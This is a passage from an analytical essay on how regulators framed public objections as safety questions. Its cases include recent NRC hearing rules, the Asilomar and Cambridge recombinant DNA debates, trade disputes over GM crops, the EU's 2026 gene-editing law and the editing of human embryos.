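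In October the NRC finished a rule on contested hearings, where residents and other opponents can challenge a license. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), a reprint of the agency's announcement, says that such hearings often took years. The NRC now aims to finish most of them in about a year. They will begin as soon as it admits an objection, while its staff are still reviewing the design. Chairman Ho Nieh said that the rule preserves public participation. An early start could help opponents, who would be heard before the staff had reached a conclusion. But they will have less time to find experts and will be arguing about a review that is still changing. A company with its own engineers can cope with that more easily than a residents' group.

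The NRC is also narrowing the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent expert panel established by Congress in the Atomic Energy Act. Under a rule the agency announced in November, the panel would concentrate on new designs and significant safety issues. The panel's chairman supported the change, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The rule is not settled; Gayed (2026), in the investment newsletter article *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, gives December 17 as the last day for public comments.

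Two government departments have gained influence over licensing. Under another October rule, a company can support its application with analyses and test data from demonstration reactors run by the Department of Energy or the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War). Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that applicants must still show how their plant differs from the demonstration. The Department of Energy inherited the AEC's task of promoting nuclear power, so companies can now formally use a promoter's evidence in the safety review.

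None of these changes lets residents raise an objection that the NRC could previously refuse to hear. The agency now has input from some new officials and must consider national benefits, such as energy supply and security, but it has no new duty to ask whether people who live beside a reactor share in those benefits. Residents have the same standing as before and less time to use it, though they can still ask their state to refuse a plant on grounds of cost.

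Unit 1 at Three Mile Island ran until 2019, when its owner closed it because it was losing money. In 2024 the owner, Constellation, announced that it would reopen the reactor and sell the electricity to Microsoft for 20 years. The ruling of April 19, 1983 would still be an obstacle for a neighbor who objects that the restart frightens her.

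## Recombinant DNA, 1973 to 1986: laboratory containment as the question

Scientists warned about their own genetic engineering experiments before any agency had clear authority over them. Researchers make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from different organisms and joining the pieces. A bacterium that takes up the joined DNA copies the foreign genes every time it divides. Most researchers used *Escherichia coli*, which grows quickly and was familiar to geneticists. Some strains live in the human gut, so an altered strain that escaped from a laboratory might infect people.

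In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*. The virus caused tumors in hamsters. As Fredrickson recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), a colleague telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment after consulting others. He then organized a conference on tumor viruses, held in January 1973. One participant said that five or ten deaths might be a small loss compared with the lives that cancer research could save. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, replied that the people who died might have no connection with the experiments and no share in the fame. He was objecting to how the risks and benefits would be distributed, but later discussions concentrated on the size of the risk.

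In June 1973, researchers at a meeting in New Hampshire learned of an enzyme that made it much easier to join DNA from any two organisms. They voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy put Paul Berg in charge. In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues) asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The eleven signatories acknowledged that nobody had demonstrated a danger. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to form a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting of "involved scientists". According to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace,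 2015), researchers everywhere observed the moratorium.

### Four days at Asilomar

The meeting ran from February 24 to 27, 1975, at the Asilomar conference center on the California coast. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, lists 155 participants, including 21 from the news media. The organizers had invited people who did this research or planned to, and experts who could help assess its hazards. A few participants worked for companies such as Merck and General Electric. Four or five were lawyers, and nobody represented laboratory technicians or the towns around the laboratories. Reporters had to hold their stories until the end. Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists, stayed away and sent an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own.

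Two of the lawyers later wrote about the experience. Dworkin (1978), in *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting*, recalled that until the third evening, the scientists in charge ignored questions about public policy or ruled them out of order. Green, in *The Law-Science Interface in Public Policy Decisionmaking*, recalled that a young molecular biologist, on learning that Green was a law professor, asked, "What are you doing here?" Green did speak on the first afternoon, and told the scientists that the government would ultimately set the policy.

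On the third evening Dworkin warned the scientists that they might have to pay damages if their work injured anyone. Lawyers would have found this elementary, but it frightened the audience, and the next day several people drafting the conference statement told him that the legal discussion had influenced it. The lawyers had been invited to discuss public policy, but their comments on the scientists' own liability had the most effect.

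The organizers of the 1975 Asilomar conference finished their draft statement overnight and handed it out at 8:30 on the last morning, with a deadline of noon. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, complained of being "railroaded". Only four or five people voted against the statement, which ended the moratorium and let most experiments resume under safeguards.

Dworkin thought the meeting looked unanimous partly because the dissenters had stayed away, and he noted that nobody discussed whether to do the research at all. He did not accuse the organizers of bad faith; they had paused their own research and invited their opponents and the press.

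### Containment and who could judge it

At Asilomar nobody knew how likely an accident was or how much harm it would do. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published that June, acknowledged that early estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive" and proposed containment as the solution. An engineered bacterium can hurt the public only if it leaves the laboratory, survives outside and then does damage. Barriers can make escape and survival unlikely even if nobody understands the damage the bacterium might do.

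Physical containment keeps organisms in the laboratory. At the lowest of the four levels in the statement, researchers did not eat or smoke at work and disinfected contaminated materials. At the highest, they worked behind air locks and showered before leaving, and the laboratory treated its exhaust air. Biological containment uses weakened bacteria that cannot live outside the laboratory and DNA carriers that cannot move into other bacteria.

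The NIH turned this scheme into guidelines in June 1976, with physical levels P1 to P4 and biological levels EK1 to EK3. At EK2, no more than 1 cell in 100 million could preserve the foreign DNA outside laboratory conditions. If an accident washed a billion such cells down a drain, about ten might do so.

Researchers then had to match each experiment to a containment level. The Asilomar statement generally required stricter containment for monkey DNA than for frog DNA, because DNA from warm-blooded animals was more likely to carry undetected viruses that could infect people. It ruled out some experiments, such as those using toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

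Applying the scale required knowing where a piece of DNA came from, what it might do and how weakened its host was. Molecular biologists knew these things and could also build the weakened bacteria, so the scheme made them the natural judges of their own experiments.

Other scientists also had a good claim to authority. The worst fear was an epidemic, and few molecular biologists had dealt with one. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had investigated outbreaks of intestinal disease, asked the members of one working group to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted that they had too little experience. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, quotes a signatory of the 1974 letter who said that most pioneers of the field had very little training in microbiology and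 did not know the usual precautions against infecting themselves. A French participant, Philippe Kourilsky, thought the meeting lacked ecologists. Framing the technology as a safety problem could therefore have given authority to several kinds of scientist, and the choice of whom to invite helped determine which kinds received it.

The NIH guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, but they did not bind companies that paid for their own research. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the guidelines at first applied only to researchers with NIH support, and other federal agencies later extended them to the work they funded.

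### Questions left off the agenda

Grace notes that the organizers explicitly excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of human beings from the meeting. A 1972 treaty already banned biological weapons, but it provided for no inspections. As the meeting closed, a Soviet delegate said that science could remain undivided in a politically divided world. His government had recently begun a secret weapons program that would use genetic engineering.

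The ethics of altering human beings reached a national forum only in 1980, when leaders of Protestant, Jewish and Catholic organizations wrote to President Carter that no agency was dealing with the issue. A presidential commission reported on the subject in 1982, but it could only give advice.

Questions about ownership went to patent officials and courts. Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, both signed the 1974 letter. That November, during the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on their method of joining and copying DNA, which eventually earned the universities more than $200 million. The NIH handled the dispute over ownership separately from its guidelines, in *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed Under DHEW Support* (1977). It let universities go on patenting such inventions on the condition that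 the companies licensing them followed the containment rules.

The Supreme Court also treated the risks of genetic research separately from the question of who could own its products. Ananda Chakrabarty, a General Electric scientist who attended Asilomar, had applied to patent a bacterium that could break down oil. Opponents argued that such patents would encourage dangerous research. In 1980 the Court ruled 5–4 that a living organism could be patented, and said that opponents should raise their concerns with Congress.

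The Asilomar conference statement warned of serious problems from large-scale use of recombinant DNA in industry, medicine and agriculture, and it deferred experiments with more than 10 liters of bacteria that could make a harmful product. *CRISPR Democracy*, a critical essay on the meeting in Issues in Science and Technology, therefore goes slightly too far in claiming that the differences between laboratory and industrial scale never entered the discussion. But the conference left the larger uses for later, and it had no way to assess organisms meant for deliberate release, because containment is a method for keeping organisms in.

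### Congress and the advisory committee

Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists at Asilomar "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." The debates were only partly private. Reporters from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and *Rolling Stone* heard them, but the public could not take part.

Members of Congress introduced about sixteen bills to regulate recombinant DNA research. Kennedy's bill would have created a national commission on which scientists were a minority, but most of the others would mainly have extended the containment rules to private laboratories. Opponents of the research had concerns beyond containment, and at a National Academy of Sciences meeting in March 1977 they sang "We shall not be cloned" and unfurled a banner quoting Hitler on the perfect race. Scientists lobbied hard against the stricter bills, new studies suggested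 that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become dangerous, and none of the bills passed.

Critics won seats on the NIH's advisory committee in 1978, when the government enlarged it and added members from outside the laboratory sciences. Issues in Science and Technology describes this as a token gesture that probably did not affect policy. The NIH began to relax the rules at about the same time, so the new members did not block the course the scientists preferred, though some of them may have agreed with it.

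### The Cambridge review board

Citizens had more influence in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory in 1976. Mayor Alfred Vellucci presided over public hearings that summer. According to the transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), he told Harvard's scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room did not know their abbreviations. On July 7 the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, and asked for a board to study them. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) complained that Harvard had arranged the list of speakers on both sides and that work at lower containment levels could continue.

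The city manager, James Sullivan, had to choose the board, and many people advised him to appoint biologists because the subject was so complex. He refused because biologists disagreed about the hazards, and he thought he would struggle to find knowledgeable ones who had not already made up their minds (Sullivan 1976). He also refused to balance supporters against opponents, because both sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He appointed nine residents, among them a structural engineer, a nun who worked at a hospital, a former mayor, a nurse, a community activist and Sheldon Krimsky, who taught urban and environmental policy at Tufts University. Two members were doctors, one of them a specialist in infectious diseases, but no member did research with recombinant DNA.

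Sullivan asked the board whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. The board could hire consultants, examine laboratory plans and request reports from the universities. Cambridge Day reports that it ran itself like a jury and met twice a week for four months. The members heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. They concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules somewhat stricter than the NIH's.

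The council adopted nearly all of the board's proposals on February 7, 1977, by nine votes to none. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) covered every laboratory in the city, including private ones outside the NIH's authority. P3 experiments had to use weakened bacteria of at least grade EK2, and the city banned experiments that the NIH considered more hazardous. Each institution's safety committee needed a representative of the technicians and at least one outsider whom the city approved. Laboratories had to try to monitor whether the bacteria had colonized their workers. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure. Vellucci voted for the ordinance, although he had wanted a total ban.

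Cambridge shows that a safety framing need not exclude people without technical training. The board learned enough to judge the evidence, and it gave new attention to technicians, who would be the first to fall ill. This was a relatively easy case because the board agreed with Harvard on the main question, so nobody found out what the university would have done after a refusal. But the city had real power, since the council had already stopped some experiments for months. In 2009 anyone who wanted to use recombinant DNA in Cambridge still needed a city permit, according to the Cambridge Public Health Department's *Cambridge Biosafety Committee Policies Procedures 2009* (2009).

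The law helps explain the contrast with nuclear power. California had to present its reactor moratorium as an economic measure because federal law preempted state regulation of nuclear safety. No federal statute covered recombinant DNA, so Cambridge could regulate it openly as a danger. Residents may have had no say in reactor safety because of preemption rather than because the question was technical.

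Sullivan had given new people a say on safety, but the board's task did not include considering who would profit from the research or whether genetic engineering was right.

### Berg's defense and the historians

Berg defended the narrow agenda for decades. He argued that the scientists had less than four days and could agree on laboratory safety but not on the ethics of uses that were still speculative. Research resumed, and the epidemics and cancers people had feared did not appear. Issues in Science and Technology quotes his 2008 judgment that the meeting let geneticists "push research to its limits without endangering public health".

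The health record supports the decision to resume research. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH when it issued the guidelines, wrote fifteen years later that none of the hypothetical hazards had emerged. It is less clear that containment deserves the credit. The NIH substantially relaxed its rules from the end of 1978, and many experiments moved to ordinary laboratories. Most of the experiments were probably never very dangerous, because if the stricter barriers had been preventing disease, some should have appeared after the rules were relaxed.

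In Cambridge, a group of mostly lay people reached a unanimous decision on safety in a few months. This supports Berg's claim that a limited question makes agreement easier, but not his claim that the participants have to be specialists.

Krimsky, who had served on the Cambridge board, argued in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) that leading scientists turned a debate about the social uses of genetics into a technical problem they could solve. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright compared the United States with Britain, where trade unions had seats on the national advisory group. She thought defining the issue as a laboratory hazard helped scientists and their funders keep control, and that commercial competition contributed much to the later relaxation of the rules. The timing fits her account, as companies were by then competing to produce human insulin in bacteria, but it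 also fits Berg's, because the evidence on *E. coli* had become more reassuring.

Hurlbut (2025) wrote in *Taking responsibility*, an essay in *Science* for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar, that the meeting's main legacy was a model of scientific self-regulation. He argued that the model may win public acquiescence and protect scientists' autonomy for a while, but that it has eventually produced "reactive distrust". The best evidence for his view is the later disputes over genetically modified crops, many of which concerned questions that Asilomar had left out. But patients accepted insulin from engineered bacteria with little protest when it reached the market in 1982. If the meeting had made people distrust genetic engineering, the insulin should have met resistance too. People may have cared more about getting a useful drug than about who had written the laboratory rules.

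### The 2025 anniversary

By its fiftieth anniversary, Asilomar had become a model for other fields, including AI, and AI researchers had agreed on principles there in 2017. In February 2025, about 300 people from 25 countries met at the same center to discuss the future of biotechnology. The organizers invited artists, social scientists and Indigenous organizations as well as biologists, and included biological weapons and environmental releases in the program. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist, told Michigan Public (2025) that he no longer thought researchers alone should decide how science moves forward.

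The 2025 participants produced 27 "entreaties", urgent requests for others to engage with a problem, each needing support from only 10 percent of them. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) compares these with the single statement of 1975. The scientists in 1975 had committed themselves to restrictions that the NIH could turn into rules, whereas the entreaties committed nobody. This gives some support to Berg's view that a broad agenda makes agreement harder, but the 2025 organizers did not require a consensus. The 1975 participants also had much stronger reasons to agree, because a moratorium was holding up their research and the NIH was waiting for advice.

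### The Coordinated Framework

In 1983 the NIH approved the first outdoor test of engineered bacteria, which were meant to protect potato plants from frost. The activist Jeremy Rifkin and his allies sued under the National Environmental Policy Act, and in 1984 a federal judge stopped the test because the NIH had not properly studied its environmental effects. An appeals court largely agreed the next year. The NIH had written its rules for laboratories, and the new industry wanted to know who could approve a product for use in a field.

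In June 1986, the Reagan administration issued the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which created no new agency and called for no new law. It assigned foods and drugs to the Food and Drug Administration, plants that might act as pests to the Department of Agriculture, and pesticides and some microbes to the Environmental Protection Agency. The agencies would judge a product mainly by its characteristics and intended use, and would not consider it more dangerous just because it was genetically engineered.

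This is a sensible way to estimate hazards. If two plants have the same genes and grow in the same field, they pose the same danger however a breeder made them. But some people objected to moving genes between species at all, or to letting a company own a living thing. They were not disputing any estimate of danger, and none of the three agencies was responsible for answering them.

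## Genetically modified crops and gene editing, 1986 to 2026

American farmers began planting genetically modified (GM) crops on a large scale in 1996. Most of the early varieties tolerated a weedkiller or produced their own insecticide. Monsanto, the market leader, patented its genes and had farmers sign contracts that forbade them to save seed for the next season. Some critics objected to this control over seed. Others feared for small farms or did not want to eat engineered food. The agencies in the 1986 framework assessed hazards, so critics had to raise these objections elsewhere.

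Patent courts heard the objection about seed only as a question of infringement. Vernon Bowman, an Indiana farmer, bought soybeans from a grain elevator, planted them and saved seed from the plants that survived weedkiller. In 2013 the Supreme Court unanimously held that he had copied a patented invention. The Justice Department had also looked into competition in the seed industry, but closed its inquiry in 2012 without acting. Economists at the Department of Agriculture later calculated that seed prices for crops grown mainly from GM seed rose 463 percent between 1990 and 2020, while the prices farmers received for their crops rose 56 percent. Farmers kept buying the seed, so it was probably worth the price to them, but they had good reason to argue about how much of the gain the companies kept.

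People who objected on religious or cultural grounds did no better at first. In *Alliance for Bio-Integrity v. Shalala* (2000), a group that included scientists and clergy asked for labels on GM food, partly so believers could follow their dietary rules. A federal judge held that the Food and Drug Administration could not require labels merely because consumers wanted them. Congress passed a law requiring disclosure of GM food in 2016, and companies had to comply from 2022.

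### Risk assessment in trade law

Countries that wanted to keep GM products out faced a similar limit in international trade law. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which settles trade disputes between governments, has an agreement on "sanitary and phytosanitary" (SPS) measures, which are rules on food safety and the health of animals and plants. Under the agreement, which took effect in 1995, a country may choose how much risk to accept, even none. But it must base a restriction on a risk assessment, and it may not keep it without "sufficient scientific evidence". If there is too little evidence for an assessment, a government can impose a provisional restriction while it looks for more.

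Assessors may count some economic losses, such as the harvest an imported beetle would destroy and the cost of eradicating the beetle. The agreement does not mention income that small farmers might lose to a cheaper competitor.

The SPS agreement's evidence requirement gives exporters, including those in poor countries, a way to contest a government that calls foreign food dangerous to shelter its own farmers. Restrictions with no health purpose fall under other trade agreements, which generally require equal treatment of foreign and domestic goods, with limited exceptions. Busch, Grove-White and three other scholars pointed out in *Amicus Curiae Brief* (2004), a submission to a WTO panel, that only the SPS agreement demands scientific evidence even from a country that treats foreign and domestic goods alike. A country that justifies a ban on health grounds therefore takes on the heaviest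 burden of proof.

### The EC-Biotech ruling

The panel was hearing a complaint that the United States, Canada and Argentina had brought against Europe in 2003. In June 1999, five governments in the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union (EU), had said they would block new approvals of GM products until the Community had stricter rules on labeling and tracing them. Europeans had recently learned from mad cow disease that official assurances about food could be wrong. Six countries had also banned some GM products that had passed the Community's scientific review. According to UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, the United States also blamed the European moratorium on approvals for restrictions in some developing countries.

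The panel published its report on September 29, 2006. According to a WTO summary (2006), it found that Europe had applied a general moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, although European officials had denied that one existed. The panel found that the moratorium had caused "undue delays", and it found such delays for 24 of the 27 products at issue. But it rejected the claim that the moratorium itself needed a risk assessment, because it considered postponing approvals a procedural decision. It therefore ruled against the moratorium because of the delay, without finding that Europe's caution was unscientific.

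The six countries' bans fared worse, because the panel found that none was based on the kind of risk assessment the SPS agreement requires. The Community's scientific committees had already assessed the products, so it was also hard to argue that there was too little evidence for an assessment.

The panel did not give the verdict on GM food itself that many people had hoped for. *Peter Van den Bossche on Biotech* (2006), a commentary on a trade-law blog, notes that the panel did not decide whether GM products are generally safe, whether they are "like" conventional ones, or whether Europe may require approval before they go on sale. The panel also did not review the scientific committees' conclusions.

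The panel also took no position on whether the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act against serious harm before they have full proof, is a general rule of international law. It says in its full report, WTO's *European Communities* (2006), that it considered several provisions Europe had cited from a treaty on GM organisms, including one on socio-economic effects, but did not find it "necessary or appropriate" to rely on them. It did accept that a law can serve both health and another purpose, and that the part serving the other purpose might be lawful under a different trade agreement. This left governments some room to act for reasons other than health, if they were willing to state them.

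Europe did not appeal, and the ruling changed little in the shops. Lieberman and Zito, in *Contested frames*, note that the panel imposed no sanctions and that GM foods were still hard to find in Europe four years later. Supermarkets had dropped them because customers, who can refuse a product without a risk assessment, did not want them.

### Restating an objection as a hazard

European law probably did more than the WTO to push governments toward claims about health. A country could ban an approved GM product only by citing new evidence of a risk to people or the environment. A minister whose voters disliked foreign control of seed therefore had to find a hazard, and claiming one brought the ban under the SPS agreement, which required a risk assessment that the minister did not have.

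Even the scholars who wanted a broader discussion adapted to this. Busch and colleagues argued that public values help determine which harms count as hazards, and that assessing a technology as uncertain as GM crops requires public deliberation. They may well have been right, but they asked the panel to widen the meaning of "risk assessment" because that was the term it had to interpret.

There is good evidence that many people's objections were broader than safety. Claire Marris, Brian Wynne and colleagues ran focus groups in five European countries for *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (2001). Participants asked why anyone needed GM crops, who would benefit, and whether regulators had learned from past mistakes. Most of their questions did not depend on mistaken beliefs about genetics, and few participants demanded zero risk.

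A single weak study shows what could happen once health evidence became so valuable. In 2012 the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini and colleagues reported tumors in rats that had eaten GM maize or drunk the weedkiller used with it. They compared nine treated groups of each sex with one control group, and every group had only ten rats. The strain often develops tumors anyway. Suppose that 70 percent of untreated rats would do so over the two years of the study (an assumed figure). At least nine rats in a group of ten would then have tumors about 15 percent of the time. The probability that this would happen in at least one of nine groups, with no effect from the maize or the weedkiller, is about

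$$1 - (1 - 0.15)^9 = 0.77$$

A striking result in some group was therefore more likely than not. The journal retracted the paper in 2013 as inconclusive, although another journal republished it. Kenya had already banned imports of GM food, citing the study, and it kept the ban until a drought in 2022. The EU paid for larger feeding studies, which found no harm. Nobody has shown that Séralini himself was presenting some other objection as a safety concern. But people who opposed GM crops for many reasons cited his study as evidence, and toxicologists spent years on a question that had little to do with who owned the seed.

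In 2016 the US National Academies reviewed hundreds of studies and found no substantiated evidence that GM foods were less safe to eat than conventional ones. By then, critics who had relied on health claims had made their other complaints easier to dismiss. Defenders of GM crops had fared badly too, since they had not persuaded most of the public. A 2015 Pew Research Center survey found that 88 percent of American scientists thought GM foods were safe to eat, but only 37 percent of the public did. Misinformation could explain much of this gap, but we would also expect a gap if people who dislike a technology for other reasons learn that officials will only answer objections about safety.

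### Mexico's corn

A recent dispute between the United States and Mexico gives a closer look at this incentive. *Analysis of Dec. 20, 2024 Final Report in USMCA case*, by the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy (IATP), a US group that sided with Mexico, traces Mexico's policy to a campaign called Sin Maíz No Hay País ("Without Corn, There Is No Country"). The campaigners wanted to protect native corn and the culture around it. Then-President Andrés Manuel López Obrador also wanted the country to depend less on imported food.

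In February 2023, Mexico's president, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, banned GM corn in tortillas and dough and told his agencies to replace it gradually in other food and in animal feed. His decree cited peasant communities and culinary heritage as well as biodiversity and health. The United States challenged it under the US-Mexico-Canada trade agreement (USMCA), which has rules on health measures similar to those of the World Trade Organization.

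Mexico's best scientific argument was that Mexicans eat far more corn than Americans do, often as lightly processed dough, so corn that is safe in the American diet might not be safe in theirs. Researchers could have tested this, but Mexico did not carry out a suitable assessment before it acted, and instead sent the panel a great deal of scientific literature.

The panel ruled unanimously for the United States on all seven claims, as FeedNavigator's *US secures victory for its corn growers in dispute with Mexico* (2025) reported. In *Mexico — measures concerning genetically engineered corn* (2024), the USMCA panel treated both policies as health measures and found that neither was based on international standards or an appropriate risk assessment. Mexico had also invoked an exception for public morals, citing native corn and Indigenous livelihoods, but this defense failed. According to the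 Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy, the sanitary and phytosanitary rules "eclipsed" these reasons. The US government treated the dispute as simply a question of evidence. In a USDA statement, Agriculture Secretary Tom Vilsack said the decree ran counter to decades of evidence that agricultural biotechnology was safe.

The panel accepted that Mexico's concerns were genuine and suggested that they "be channeled into an appropriate risk assessment process". This is sensible advice for concerns about weedkiller residues in tortillas, but a risk assessment can't determine how much native corn should matter to Mexicans.

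The case only partly supports the idea of an incentive. The trade rules made the health claim the most important one once the dispute began, but they did not create it. The decree mentioned health before the United States complained, and many Mexicans probably did think GM corn was bad for them.

Mexico withdrew the import restrictions in February 2025. President Claudia Sheinbaum had already promised a ban on planting GM corn, according to Mexico News Daily. In March, Congress added the ban to the constitution, which now describes corn as an "element of national identity". The cultural objection became law without any claim about toxicity. American exporters lost little, since the amendment covers only corn grown in Mexico.

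### Laws that admit other grounds

Some laws let officials consider more than hazard from the start. Norway's Gene Technology Act of 1993 requires people to produce and use GM organisms in an "ethically justifiable and socially acceptable manner". When officials decide whether to allow a release, they must give "considerable weight" to whether it will be "of benefit to society" and promote sustainable development. The act also requires safety, so officials cannot approve a dangerous release because it would benefit society.

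Norwegian officials must apply these criteria to every application. By the mid-2020s they had allowed imports of a few carnations with altered colors, but no GM crop for food or farming. It is hard to tell how many refusals depended on the wider criteria, because refusals have usually also cited possible harm to health or the environment.

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, the treaty that Europe cited in the WTO case, governs trade in living GM organisms. More than 170 countries have joined it, but the United States, Canada and Argentina have not. Article 26 allows governments to "take into account, consistent with their international obligations, socio-economic considerations", but only those that arise from effects on biodiversity, especially on its value to Indigenous and local communities. A farmer's complaint about the price of seed would not qualify unless it had some connection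 to biodiversity. The reference to international obligations also means that trade law still applies.

No reliable count of decisions under Article 26 exists, because governments usually act under their own laws, and in 2018 the parties were still working on voluntary guidance. A government may rely on safety even when it has heard other arguments, as India, which belongs to the protocol, did in 2010. Its environment minister held public hearings on an insect-resistant eggplant, where farmers and activists complained about corporate control of seed. He discussed this complaint in his decision but suspended the crop until independent studies could establish that it was safe.

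The EU went furthest in 2015, when Directive 2015/412 gave member states the power to restrict the cultivation of an approved GM crop on grounds that include "socio-economic impacts", "agricultural policy objectives" and "land use". Their reasons must not conflict with the EU's assessment of environmental risk. This reverses the incentive to argue about safety, because a government that disputes the assessment weakens its own case.

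Seventeen countries and four regions opted out in 2015. Nearly all used a temporary procedure that let a government ask the seed company, without giving a reason, to exclude its territory, and the companies did not object. So the directive had a wide effect, but governments have rarely had to defend a socio-economic reason for opting out.

France offers something close to a controlled comparison. The government banned an insect-resistant maize called MON 810 in 2008, 2012 and 2014, alleging a hazard each time, and the country's highest administrative court annulled all three bans. The opt-out kept the same maize out of French fields without the government having to allege anything. As with California's reactor moratorium, the kind of reason the law required decided the outcome. The directive covers only cultivation, though, and European farmers still feed their animals imported GM soybeans.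 The European Commission proposed letting countries restrict the use of GM imports as well, but the European Parliament rejected this in October 2015.

### The EU's rules on gene-edited plants

Gene editing changes DNA at a chosen place, often without adding genes from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court held that plants made by such newer methods fell under the existing GM rules. On June 17, 2026, the EU adopted a separate law for many of these plants. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls it the most radical change in the EU's regulation of GM organisms in three decades. According to the European Commission, the law entered into force on July 16, 2026, but will not apply until July 17, 2028.

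The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) divides these plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants that could also have arisen in nature or through conventional breeding. The regulation limits the number and size of the changes allowed in this category and excludes plants edited to tolerate herbicides or make a known insecticide. Once a plant has Category 1 status, the EU will treat it almost like any other crop. All other plants made with these techniques fall into Category 2, which stays under the GM rules with some adjustments.

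Officials who verify Category 1 status will compare a plant's DNA with set criteria. The regulation describes this as a technical task that "does not involve any risk assessment or risk management considerations". The 1983 division between risk assessment and risk management left objections about fairness to the managers, but Category 1 has no management step at which anyone could raise them. Countries also lose the 2015 opt-out for Category 1 plants but keep it for Category 2, because the EU accepts that growing GM crops is an issue with "strong national, regional and local dimensions".

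Lawmakers dealt with ownership through a separate process. Applicants must disclose the relevant patents they know of, but a patent cannot affect a plant's category. The Commission must study how patents affect breeders, farmers and competition, set up an expert group and oversee a code of conduct. It may propose further laws if it finds problems. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026) reports other safeguards, including a right for farmers to save and replant seed and a ban on patents for traits that occur in nature. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) presents these as ways to keep seed affordable. Critics quoted in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) said lawmakers had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders.

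Category 1 seed must carry a label, but food made from it need not, so shoppers will often be unable to identify it. Consumers who object to the technique itself can still avoid most of these plants by buying organic food, because organic farmers may not use them.

### Editing human embryos

Researchers had meanwhile begun to edit human embryos. An edit made in an embryo can pass to all later generations, who cannot consent to it, so it raises a question of consent as well as safety. In December 2015 the US, British and Chinese science academies held an international summit in Washington. The organizers said it would be irresponsible to create edited children until scientists had resolved the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus" that the use was appropriate.

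Sheila Jasanoff, J. Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha published *CRISPR Democracy* in Issues in Science and Technology shortly before the summit, fearing that the academies would repeat the narrow agenda of Asilomar. *CRISPR Democracy* argues that scientists begin by reducing the issue to the risks they know best, so the public has to defer to them. Questions about whose diseases researchers will treat, or who can afford the treatment, come up only when a product is already on the market and investors and patent holders have a stake in the answer. Critics who raise these questions late can seem not to understand the science, even though they are not objecting to it.

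Their best example is insulin. Thirty-five years after Genentech made it with engineered bacteria, some Americans still could not afford it. But other rich countries use the same technology and pay a fraction of the American price. This suggests that American drug pricing is to blame, and the 1975 meeting of biologists would have had little power over that even if it had included more people. Congress did have that power, and in 2022 it capped what older patients on Medicare pay for insulin at $35 a month. The argument is stronger for choices that are hard to reverse, such as a genetic change that people pass on to their descendants.

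The paper favored a process proposed by the National Research Council in 1996, in which experts and the public return to the original question as they learn more, so that an early framing does not settle everything that follows. It did not call for replacing risk assessment with a vote. It also argued that refusing a technology should remain possible. In Germany, 11 members of the national ethics council had opposed any genetic testing of embryos before implantation, but parliament allowed it, only under strict conditions.

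In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies relaxed the academies' second condition. It concluded that trials of heritable editing might be permissible for serious diseases, under strict oversight and with continuing public discussion, but did not require a consensus first. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Days after his announcement, the organizers of a second summit, in Hong Kong, called his work irresponsible but said it was time to define a "responsible translational pathway" toward clinical trials. Critics thought this showed that the academies had already assumed an answer to the question of whether to edit embryos at all.

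He's experiment also gave the academies a good reply. He had exposed two children to unknown risks for little medical benefit, since doctors had safer ways to prevent infection. People who disagree about patents, disability or the meaning of parenthood can still agree that nobody should do this. Every side accepts safety as a condition, and only specialists can find out whether an edit has damaged other parts of the genome. A finding that the technique is unsafe also prevents its use without anyone having to settle the moral disagreements first. In 2020 an international commission formed by the academies set out what researchers would have to prove, and left each country to decide whether to permit heritable editing.

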